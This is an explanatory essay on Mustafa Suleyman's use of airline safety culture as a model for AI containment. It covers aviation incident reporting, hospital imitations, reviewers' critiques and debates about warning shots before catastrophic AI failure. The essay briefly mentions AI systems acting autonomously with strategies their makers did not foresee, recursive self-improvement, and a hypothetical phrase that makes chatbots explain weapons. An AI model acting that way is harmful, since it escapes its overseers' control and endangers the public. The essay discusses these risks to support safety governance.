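# Airline safety as a model for AI in Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave

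## What the book proposes and how it uses the airlines

*The Coming Wave* is a 2023 book about how societies might keep control of powerful technologies that spread fast, mainly artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology (the engineering of new or altered organisms). Mustafa Suleyman, a British technology entrepreneur, wrote it with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. Towards the end, Suleyman presents airlines as a model for AI companies. He argues that flying became safe because the industry learned from its failures and shared the lessons, and that AI developers should do the same.

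The comparison is short, but it depends on a historical claim about why aircraft seldom crash and on an assumption that AI resembles aviation closely enough for the same habits to work. In interviews, Suleyman has also used aircraft to make a different point, about government licensing.

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Google bought the company in 2014. He later became a Google vice president, then co-founded Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, and was running it when the book came out. He has since become chief executive of Microsoft AI, so the duties he proposes for AI companies would fall on his own employer.

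### Containment and the ten steps

The central term in *The Coming Wave* is containment, which Suleyman and Bhaskar define as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies." For Suleyman, it also covers regulation, technical safety work, the ownership of companies and the habits of engineers. He thinks containment is difficult because inventors lose control of what they invent. One of his examples, in a passage that Rowe (2025) reprints in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, is Henry Ford, who had no way to prevent car accidents.

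Wally Boston, in a summary titled *The Coming Wave*, describes four features of AI and synthetic biology that make containment harder still. Asymmetry means that a single program or a small group can have enormous effects, and that one fault can spread through a whole connected system. Hyper-evolution means that developers now improve even biological tools at about the pace of software. Omni-use means that one technology serves so many civilian and military purposes that nobody can list them in advance. Autonomy means that systems act without a person approving each step, sometimes using strategies their makers did not foresee.

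Aeroplanes first appear in the book as an example of a technology that nobody contained. In the opening chapter Suleyman puts them among the inventions that follow a single law, by which each "gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates." His examples of partial success include the moratoriums on chemical and biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out substances that damage the ozone layer. But Suleyman and Bhaskar also describe the goal, contained technology, as "technology whose modes of failure are known, managed, and mitigated." Aviation fits that description very well, because engineers and investigators came to understand how planes fail, even though planes spread everywhere. The airline comparison is therefore much more useful as a guide to containing failures than to containing spread, the problem that occupies most of the book.

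Suleyman proposes ten steps, which he pictures as concentric circles widening outward from the laboratory. The first three are technical safety, audits and choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips. The next six are responsible makers, reformed businesses, governments, international alliances, culture and popular movements. The tenth is coherence, meaning that the other nine must reinforce one another. He warns that no step is enough on its own.

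### The culture step

The airline comparison appears in the eighth step, "Culture: Respectfully Embracing Failure." Suleyman and Bhaskar begin by complaining that the technology industry "talks a big game" about embracing failure but rarely does so when the failure concerns privacy, safety or a technical breach.

The complaint depends on distinguishing two meanings of failure. A founder who boasts of having failed usually means that nobody bought the product, and investors bore most of the loss. When a language model spreads misinformation or a drug makes patients ill, outsiders are harmed, and the company fears lawsuits and embarrassment. At that point, *The Coming Wave* says, "a culture of secrecy takes over," a line quoted by Hurt (2023), a software executive.

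Suleyman proposes that when a technology company encounters "any kind of risk, downside, or failure mode," its first duty should be to "safely communicate to the wider world." This very broad wording covers both what aviation calls accidents, which involve death, serious injury or major damage, and what it calls incidents, which are lesser events that affected or could have affected safety. It also covers risks that have so far harmed nobody. "The wider world" includes rivals and the public as well as any regulator. A company can hardly know the cause of a failure on the first day, so the duty makes most sense as prompt notice followed by a post-mortem, which is a published account of what went wrong, why, and what the company changed.

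The word "respectfully" refers to how everyone else should respond when a company admits a failure. If the press, customers and competitors treat each admission as a scandal, companies will stop making them. Boston, summarizing the step, writes that technology companies should be encouraged to report.

The rest of the step concerns restraint. Suleyman wants scientists to adopt something like the doctors' Hippocratic oath. In extracts that a reader copied onto LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page, he also names two boundaries that developers should not cross, autonomy and recursive self-improvement (an AI system repeatedly making itself more capable). He adds that such commitments "can't just operate as laws or corporate mantras." They have to become part of how engineers think, with less of the "just-go-for-it" attitude and more curiosity about what might happen. So by culture he means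 something a company could lack even if it complied with every rule.

### The argument from aviation, premise by premise

Two readers of the book describe the comparison in similar terms. *Learning from failure*, a column about innovation, attributes to Suleyman the belief that a culture of failure is the reason civil aviation is as safe as it is. Peter McCluskey, in a review of *The Coming Wave*, reports that Suleyman wants openness about failures similar to what the world has achieved for plane crashes. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

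1. Commercial flying is dangerous by nature and has become extremely safe.
2. A main reason is that the industry learns from its failures, through mechanisms that carry each lesson beyond the company that failed.
3. Technology companies tend to hide their safety failures.
4. AI is enough like aviation for the same practice to work there.
5. AI developers should therefore disclose failures promptly and share what they learn, and others should encourage them to do it.

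Flying has become extremely safe. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (reported in Fortune, 2025).

It is harder to establish why flying became safer. Engines, navigation, weather forecasting and pilot training all improved over the same decades, and we can't tell from a falling death rate how much each contributed. Engineering and culture can't be cleanly separated either, because they influence each other. A crash investigation may recommend a new cockpit warning, for example, which counts as engineering once manufacturers install it. Suleyman's argument can still hold, because it requires only the modest claim that flying would be noticeably more dangerous if airlines and manufacturers had kept their failures to themselves. The column goes too far in presenting the airlines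 as the one high-risk industry that truly knows how to learn from failure, since American nuclear operators set up their own body for sharing operating lessons after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Suleyman's conclusion does not depend on that stronger claim.

The claim about secrecy in technology companies is an insider's judgement from 2023, which readers can check against the public record of AI failures since then. The similarity between AI and aviation is the premise that most needs defending, and Suleyman's own four features give reasons to doubt it. One of them is hyper-evolution. The same type of airliner flies for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects thousands of later flights in nearly identical machines, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, and a finding about the old model may not hold for its successor.

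Suleyman asks for a kind of conduct in this step, while other writers have borrowed a piece of equipment from aviation. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, call for an AI counterpart to the flight recorder, the crash-resistant device that stores an aircraft's flight data and cockpit sound.

### Reporting failures while publishing less

In the same step, Suleyman asks researchers to pause and think through the consequences of their work before publishing it, which at first looks like the opposite advice. "Knowledge is a public good, but it should no longer be the default," he and Bhaskar write. Elsewhere he goes further, and P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* page quotes his view that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path." The narrow path is his name for a course between catastrophe through too much openness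 and dystopia through too much control. According to the LibraryThing extracts, he would ban the open-source release of powerful AI models.

The two requests are compatible because they concern information that readers could use in different ways. Suppose a developer discloses that its chatbot gave patients wrong drug doses, and explains the fix. Every other developer can use that information, while an attacker gains almost nothing from it. But a method for making a virus more contagious, or the complete files of a powerful model, gives a capability to anyone who downloads it. In his one-line summary of the culture step, Suleyman says developers should share failures "to quickly disseminate means of addressing them." He wants to circulate the remedies, and the word "safely" in the reporting duty leaves room to withhold the rest.

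Some failures don't fit this sorting because a description is enough to let someone reproduce them. If a developer discovers a form of words that gets any chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, a full report would reveal those words. Aviation seldom has this problem, since a report on a cracked turbine blade doesn't teach anyone how to bring down a plane, but computer security faces it constantly. In an earlier step, Suleyman draws on that field when he urges the big technology companies to share news of novel risks as security firms do with zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that a software maker has had no time to fix. Security researchers commonly warn the maker first and publish the details after a fix exists. That is a better model than the airlines for failures that are dangerous to describe, although the public sometimes has to wait for the details.

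### A different lesson in the interviews

While promoting the book, Suleyman drew another lesson from aircraft. In *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, a September 2023 Axios interview, he cited today's "unbelievably safe" planes as a case of successful containment and credited "an extremely strict licensing regime." He told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that Fortune reported that month, that safety rules had won passengers' trust. On NPR in October, he described flying as a once strange technology that people had learned to govern rigorously. In these remarks he credited the rules and did not mention airlines telling their rivals about mistakes.

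The book also proposes licensing, in its sixth step, on governments. Only "responsible certified developers" should produce the most sophisticated AI systems, and their licence would require them to assess risks, keep records and monitor the systems in use. Publishers Weekly's *The Coming Wave* (2023), an early review, highlights the same demand. Hurt quotes Suleyman's use of nuclear power to argue for licensing, since no business may build or run a reactor however it likes. In the Axios interview, the example is aircraft instead.

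Suleyman also wanted to act before AI caused serious harm, whereas many aviation rules came after crashes had shown the need for them. He told Axios that he saw no "real harm at this stage" from AI, but would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than wait. He expected to welcome government involvement once models were a hundred times larger than the most advanced ones of 2023. The airlines' record of learning from accidents lends little direct support to acting before accidents happen.

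Suleyman's later statements keep the goal of containment but are more guarded about precedents. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Mustafa Suleyman* quotes a line from his website: "AI can be an extraordinary force for good - if it's contained." In an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*, given after his move to Microsoft, he said that no element of containment "is easy or has obvious precedents," because technology has always spread. This seems at odds with his praise of aircraft as a case of successful containment. One possible explanation is that the benefits of flying spread while authorities kept control of the technology. Billions of people can buy a plane ticket, but only certified companies may build airliners or carry passengers in them. A ban on open-source release of powerful models would aim at something similar for AI.

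The case for a reporting culture and the case for licensing need different evidence. Defending a reporting culture would require showing that reporting and sharing prevent accidents by themselves, with rules and hardware held as constant as the historical record allows. Defending licensing would require knowing whether airlines under strict oversight crash less often than airlines flying similar aircraft under lax oversight, and whether a regulator could recognise a safe AI model if a company submitted one. The long fall in deaths per boarding supports both cases equally, so it is no reason to prefer one over the other. The two also differ in practice, because AI developers could start publishing post-mortems immediately, without waiting for the law that licensing would require.

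In aviation, error reporting is hard to separate from licensing. Some authorities protect people who promptly report their own honest mistakes from most penalties, and pilots value this protection partly because the same authorities can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence to lose. Suleyman allows for this connection in the book, where he insists that the ten steps work only in combination, but his interview remarks about licensing leave it out. Hospitals have tried adopting the airlines' reporting habits, and their experience bears on whether those habits do much good in another industry.

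## How airlines learn from accidents, and what happened when hospitals copied them

When an airliner crashes, the lesson has to pass through several organisations before it protects passengers on other airlines. The law requires some of these organisations to act, and others take part by choice. One example is Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, which crashed near Washington in 1974, six weeks after another airline had nearly lost a plane in the same way. The crash led to the reporting system that hospitals later copied.

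### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, the captain of Flight 514 diverted to Dulles, west of Washington, because the city's National Airport had stopped accepting landings. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were at 7,000 feet and gave them no altitude limit. The captain took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet, the height for the last part of the approach. A few minutes later he noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart, discussed it with his crew and decided again that 1,800 was right. The plane hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

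Investigators could tell what the captain was thinking because US regulations require airliners to carry flight recorders. One recorder showed the plane's altitude over the last 15 minutes, and the other had taped the cockpit conversation. From these recordings, the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concluded in its 1975 report that the instruments had worked and that the crew had descended to 1,800 feet on purpose.

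Congress requires the NTSB to find the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the country, as its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Internationally, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to open an investigation. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts can still hear lawsuits and prosecutions. To keep investigations separate from litigation, US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

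Investigators still name mistakes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend too early. But it also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, was "not responsive to the long standing, expressed needs and concerns" of pilots and airlines. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. TWA itself wrote to the FAA in July 1970, calling the confusion over approach clearances potentially disastrous. That December the FAA sent its controllers a notice about the misunderstanding, then cancelled it six months later. FAA witnesses testified at the hearing after the crash that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase.

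The NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA must reply to its recommendations but may decline them. American airlines must follow the FAA's orders. After Flight 514 crashed, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. It also made it a rule that a pilot cleared for an approach must hold the last assigned altitude until the plane reaches a published part of the route. Other countries' regulators decide whether to impose the same changes on their own airlines.

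### The earlier near-crash and the reporting system

The earlier crew, flying for United Airlines in October 1974, went down to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from Dulles. They landed safely and realised their mistake when they looked at the chart again. United had started an anonymous reporting programme that January and had promised not to punish anyone over a report, so the crew told the company.

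Linda Connell writes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that United quickly warned its own crews but that other airlines heard nothing. According to the NTSB, a United representative also contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would monitor future flights on radar when they had time. United then showed the approach to several of its pilots, who all read the chart correctly, and decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. So a way to warn other airlines might not have been enough to save Flight 514. United had treated the incident as one crew's misreading, and someone there would first have had to see that any crew could make the same mistake.

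Witnesses at the hearing testified that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. The FAA announced a national system of non-punitive reporting in May 1975 and agreed in August to let NASA run it. NASA was neutral and could not suspend anyone's licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA sets its policy and handles the reports.

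Filing a report is voluntary, and the immunity is limited. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

By 1996 NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports without revealing any reporter's identity. Nearly all came from pilots, who sent 2,452 of the 2,568 reports in March of that year. Cabin crew, mechanics, military personnel and others sent 33 between them. NASA removes the names and puts the reports in a database that anyone can search. Chris Clearfield and András Tilcsik, who wrote a book on why complex systems fail, describe one crew who could not descend quickly enough after a late change of runway. The crew reported the problem,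 and the FAA changed the procedure. The FAA could have ignored the report because, as Connell explains, NASA neither monitors nor demands corrective action.

Voluntary reports also depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. In 1997 airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies voluntarily formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. They began by looking for common causes in past accidents and agreeing on remedies, and they aimed to cut the risk of death on American airlines by 80 per cent in ten years. The FAA later reported that the risk fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, and credited new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work.

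A companion programme started in 2007 to pool data from ordinary flights, including flight-recorder data. MITRE, a non-profit contractor, removes the identities and returns the combined results. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. An airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry without learning which rival did worse, which makes it much easier for competitors to take part.

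### How much credit culture deserves

Barnett and Reig Torra's figures cover half a century of commercial flying worldwide. MIT News, their university's news service, gives the risk of death for each period:

| Period | One death per | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings | 1.7 times |
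| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings | 1.7 times |

A passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, making it about 39 times lower. The later period covers only five years, so a few crashes can change its figure a great deal. In the two safest groups of countries, 123 of the 153 passengers who died were on one China Eastern flight.

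Airline safety improved at a fairly steady pace for three decades after NASA opened its reporting system in 1976. Suleyman's argument would be stronger if progress had sped up once airlines began to share reports. The largest improvement came in 2008–2017, after the Commercial Aviation Safety Team had finished its first ten years. That timing fits the case for pooling data, but the team worked on American aviation and the figures cover the world.

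Barnett suggests a mixture of causes: technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and rigorous work by bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB. Clearfield and Tilcsik give much more credit to management and design, and sum up their view as "insight rather than oversight." The journalist and pilot James Fallows first wrote that flying is so safe because aviation has faced its errors so thoroughly. A day later, after readers objected, he added many institutions he had left out, including regulators, unions, weather forecasters and flight schools.

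In 2018–2022, airline passengers in the least safe group of countries died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the safest group. Airlines in the least safe countries fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models and can read the same published accident reports, so neither good aircraft nor access to the lessons is enough. The difference could come from culture, but it could also come from the quality of inspectors, pilot training or airports, or from maintenance budgets, and the figures can't separate these causes.

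Culture is also hard to measure. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) notes that experts struggle even to define it. The FAA relies on the psychologist James Reason's account, in which people report problems, managers treat honest mistakes fairly, and the organisation learns and can adapt. When the FAA's safety office surveyed its own staff in 2023, only 37 per cent replied.

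The prospect of paying damages gives airlines and manufacturers a reason to prevent crashes, but also a reason to keep quiet about their mistakes. Pilots have a stronger motive to prevent crashes than either, since they are on board.

The regulator imposed both remedies after Flight 514, but the arguments for them came from flight recorders, an investigation and old complaints. Reporting identifies hazards, but removing them takes further action. This is consistent with Suleyman's claim that shared lessons made flying safer, but the record does not support the idea that openness alone would have been enough.

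### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air Flight 610, crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor was sending it false readings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had also known since 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the plane's two sensors did not work on most 737 MAXs, but told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the crash.

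In a piece written before the crash, Clearfield and Tilcsik praised the 737's cockpit because its large, linked control columns let each pilot see what the other is doing. The pilots of Flight 610 had no similar way to see what MCAS was doing, and most 737 MAX crews did not know it existed.

Within ten days of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell crews how to respond if the nose kept pitching down. In December, its analysts estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software, but the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on it. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. Suleyman's reporting duty would forbid Boeing's silence before the first crash. The second crash had a different cause, since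 by then the FAA knew about the danger but settled for a stopgap.

### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River beside Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter's cockpit recorder showed that the crew never heard parts of two of the controller's messages, which he could not have known. In one, poor reception cut the word "circling", which described the jet's path to the runway. In the other, a crew member pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that".

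The danger was already on record, as the NTSB's final report describes in detail:

- Airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, about 18 a year.
- Planes and helicopters had come within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024.
- Of 523 helicopter flights that used the stretch of route where the collision happened, in the 13 months up to it, 260 had gone above the altitude limit at least once.

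Controllers at the tower had seen the problem too. After a near-collision in almost the same place in 2013, a working group there proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and members recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" is a term for traffic on the ground.

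The pattern was harder to see before the collision than it is now. Near this airport, collision-avoidance systems issued commands to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. But the systems stop issuing these commands to descending planes below 900 feet, and the collision happened at 278 feet, so the figure left out the most dangerous part of the approach.

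Data sharing had also broken down. The Army took no part in the pooled-data programme, and most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, did take part, but it had no access to the FAA's radar measurements of how close aircraft came. The FAA had the most data and still missed the risk. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), Jana Price, who led the investigators' work on safety data, also reported fear of retaliation within the FAA's air traffic organisation. Fear may have kept some people from reporting, but others still sent many warnings. Tower controllers told investigators they felt comfortable using the confidential reporting system, and they had filed about 40 reports a year.

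The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause lists the FAA's placement of the route first, followed by the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. In March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the NTSB urgently recommended keeping helicopters off that stretch of the route whenever planes were using the runway the jet had been approaching. The FAA removed the stretch from its charts three days later.

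### What hospitals copied

*To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, and it discussed NASA's aviation reporting system as a model. In May 2000 the Department of Veterans Affairs signed an agreement with NASA to build a copy for its hospitals, with legal protection to keep the reports out of court. Connell, who worked on the NASA system, wrote that the copy was already producing useful safety information, but gave no figures on whether it reduced harm to patients.

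The best-known popular case for applying airlines' approach to hospitals is *Black Box Thinking*, by the British journalist Matthew Syed. According to a notice on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet (*Black Box Thinking*, 2016), the book is about learning from mistakes by openly acknowledging and discussing them. Syed opens with Elaine Bromiley, who died in 2005 after doctors failed to get air into her lungs at the start of a routine operation. Nurses had seen what was needed, but the doctors did not act on it. Her husband, an airline pilot, expected an investigation like the one that follows a crash, but the hospital did not plan one. Syed argues that pilots treat an error as information, whereas doctors learn to treat it as a disgrace and explain it away.

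Carl Macrae, who studies how organisations manage risk, did fieldwork at five large airlines and two air safety agencies for his book *Close Calls*. John Downer, who reviewed the book for the LSE, stresses how much skilled interpretation the investigators put into each incident, since most near misses are easy to overlook. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Macrae argued that health services had copied the practice of collecting reports but neglected the work of interpreting them. They encouraged staff to report everything, treated the number of reports as a measure of safety, and had too few people to investigate them. Airlines use reports to identify new or surprising risks, which they then investigate closely.

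The measured results mostly support him. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems had picked up only 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In a 2010 study of patient records at ten North Carolina hospitals, Landrigan and colleagues found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant fall in the rate between 2002 and 2007, although the state had been unusually active on patient safety.

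Teamwork training had better results. In the late 1970s, airlines began teaching junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen, and the veterans' hospitals later adapted the method for surgery. In a 2010 study, Neily and colleagues compared 74 of these hospitals that had given the training with 34 that had not yet given it. Surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in the trained group and 7 per cent in the other. The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, so the trained ones may have differed in other ways.

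Checklists, which hospitals also borrowed from aviation, had less consistent results. Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world and reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists as the province began requiring hospitals to report on their use. Deaths there went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. One plausible reason for the difference is that the eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their staff, while many in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

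In 2017 England copied a different part of the airline model by setting up a national body to investigate failures in health care without assigning blame. It hired the head of Britain's air accident investigators to run it. The body can recommend changes to hospitals but, like the NTSB, cannot order them.

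## How reviewers and critics judged the comparison

Few reviewers of *The Coming Wave* discussed the airline comparison, though Peter McCluskey and A. Pichipoo Raja did. Others commented on the culture step without mentioning airlines, or judged the ten steps as a whole, so their praise or criticism doesn't show whether they think aviation is a good model for AI.

### The reviewers who mentioned aviation

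Suleyman hopes for the kind of openness about AI failures that exists around plane crashes. McCluskey, in one sentence of his review, thinks Suleyman is somewhat optimistic about how gradually those failures will become more serious. If an early failure is bad enough, nobody will be able to apply its lessons.

In a review for Air Power Journal, Raja (2025), a wing commander at the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi, accepts the book's history of airline safety. He repeats its point that a person is statistically safer in an aircraft than at home, and credits a safety culture that people in the industry absorbed over generations. But he finds nothing new in Suleyman's solutions and thinks some of them contradict the book's own account of how technology spreads. He argues, for example, that nobody could enforce the measures on non-state actors, who are the most likely to use the technology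 to do harm. He doesn't address the further difficulty that AI companies may not have generations to develop a similar culture.

### Verdicts on the culture step and the whole plan

Kirkus Reviews called developing "a culture of caution" among AI developers the key step in the plan. That is high praise for the eighth step, but a company can be cautious without disclosing its failures. Susanna Winter (2024), a law firm's research librarian, listed a culture of sharing and learning among the things Suleyman considers vital, but did not assess it.

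Joshua Huminski, of the Center for the Study of the Presidency & Congress, came closer to endorsing the airlines' approach. In his review for Diplomatic Courier, he wrote that a culture of disclosing failures would improve the whole field through repeated learning. But he was skeptical about the politics, writing in October 2023, when the House of Representatives had no Speaker and Congress could barely pass a budget. He thought a global convention on AI weapons very unlikely and suspected that governments would manage only to limit the damage. These doubts weigh heavily against treaties and licensing, but less against post-mortems, which need no new law.

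Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs were harsher in their 2024 review, *AI's Wave*, which calls many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their main example is Suleyman's "Apollo program" for AI safety, not the culture step. They argue that landing on the moon was a daunting engineering problem, while AI safety more closely resembles ending poverty. They also complain that the book's "we" variously means its two authors, AI researchers, engineers in general, the West or all humanity. Suleyman admits that no working "we" exists and proposes to build one.

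This second complaint does apply to the airline comparison. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team had specific members, each of which could send someone to a meeting. Suleyman proposes a duty to inform "the wider world" but doesn't say who must receive a report, investigate it or act on it.

In Joint Force Quarterly, Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood (2025) agreed with Suleyman about the dangers but thought he relied too much on nation-states. They argued that containment has to be international because almost anyone could eventually use American or Chinese advances. Aviation has had an international treaty for decades, which supports the comparison. But the wide gap in death rates between countries shows that shared rules work unevenly.

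Other reviewers disagreed about Suleyman's ten-step plan. Noah Giansiracusa, in the Washington Post, found the suggestions "remarkably broad and balanced". Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, called most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost. Khansa Qureshi (2023), of an aerospace and security institute in Islamabad, thought the plan's success depended on implementation. The Center for Genetics and Society's *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future* accuses the book of dismissing the difficulty of global regulation, and notes that Google cancelled an outside ethics council, part of Suleyman's governance work there, nine days after announcing it. Neither Worley nor Qureshi mentions airlines, although both work for aviation-related institutions.

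### Whether failures will become serious gradually

An invented example shows how McCluskey's objection works. Suppose that AI developers need 200 failures to learn how to make a certain kind of system safe. Suppose also that each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being irrecoverable, meaning that it does damage nobody can undo. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all 200 without an irrecoverable one is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent. The chance of meeting at least one is:

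1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18 per cent

The answer depends heavily on the assumed odds. At 1 in 10,000 the chance falls to about 2 per cent, and at 1 in 100 it rises to about 87 per cent. Nobody knows the true odds for AI, or whether 200 is close to the right number of failures.

Assuming constant odds also favours Suleyman more than McCluskey would, because McCluskey worries that later failures may suddenly be much worse. If each of the first hundred failures had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, and each of the second hundred had a 1 in 100 chance, the overall chance of a catastrophe would be about 64 per cent. After the first hundred, a company would probably have seen nothing alarming.

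But the same arithmetic supports sharing. If ten developers kept their failures secret, each would have to go through its own 200. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of any one failure being irrecoverable, the chance of at least one irrecoverable failure among the 2,000 would be about 86 per cent. If the developers shared every lesson, and every lesson applied to all of them, 200 failures would be enough and the chance would return to 18 per cent. So McCluskey's argument against relying on learning from failure, though good, doesn't justify keeping failures secret.

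Aviation never faced this problem, because no single crash prevented investigators from studying it or other aircraft from flying afterwards. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, counts more than 89,000 aircraft accidents and about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation since powered flight began. The first accident happened in 1903, on the same day as the first flights, and the first death came five years later.

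Higgins, who studies aviation safety at the University of North Dakota and was not reviewing the book, thinks today's AI industry resembles early aviation. He points out that airlines now look for warning signs in ordinary flights instead of waiting for crashes. AI developers could likewise study small failures and near misses, and perhaps never have to learn from a catastrophe.

Some AI leaders believe such warnings have already come. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Suleyman's former partner at DeepMind, described the cyber risks from current AI as "warning shots", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He used them to argue for a standards body that would test the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. His argument roughly follows the reply to McCluskey, in which a lesser danger is supposed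 to prompt action against a greater one.

The view that AI will change the world slowly also supports the reply. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject scenarios of a sudden leap in AI capability. They argue that AI has its impact when people turn better methods into applications and those applications spread. If they are right, many failures should happen while the systems still have limited reach.

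Warnings help only if they resemble the later danger. Developers would learn a good deal about hacking from a series of AI-assisted break-ins, but much less about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Gradual adoption also does not protect against a failure inside a laboratory before release. Time may be short, because Hassabis thought that the cyber capabilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open-source models within 18 months.

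A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity is not prepared to make full use of one. Aviation partly supports this pessimism, since years of reported close calls did not prevent the 2025 collision over the Potomac.

Yudkowsky's stronger claim is about the "critical first try", the first time people run an AI that could destroy them and have no second chance if it goes wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* summarises the usual reply, which is that this idea misleads people about their ability to learn from earlier failures. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems will still hold for a much stronger one. The disagreement can't be resolved from the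 airline record, because no new airliner has ever put all of humanity at risk on its first flight.

### Airliners and AI on the book's four features

Raja's charge of contradiction is easiest to test against the four features that Suleyman says make AI hard to contain. Several researchers have compared AI with aviation on similar points, though their work is not about his book.

AI differs from aviation most clearly in its hyper-evolution. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that aviation needed 50 years to cut deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres about a hundredfold. He suggests that AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that fast-changing capabilities make it hard to audit a model before release. Speed also has one advantage, because a developer that runs a model on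 its own servers can change it for every user at once, whereas airlines have to modify their planes one by one. Some lessons also remain useful after a model is replaced, such as how a company came to overlook its own test results.

Barak says that developers of omni-use AI can't track a single outcome like "landed safely", because a general system can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) says that harms differ in form, setting and victims, and that new abilities may appear after release and cause kinds of incident that nobody planned for. This makes reporting harder than in aviation, where a pilot who descends too low knows roughly what to report and to whom. If a hospital, a bank and a school use the same model, each may see a different problem, and none may realise that the problems share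 a cause.

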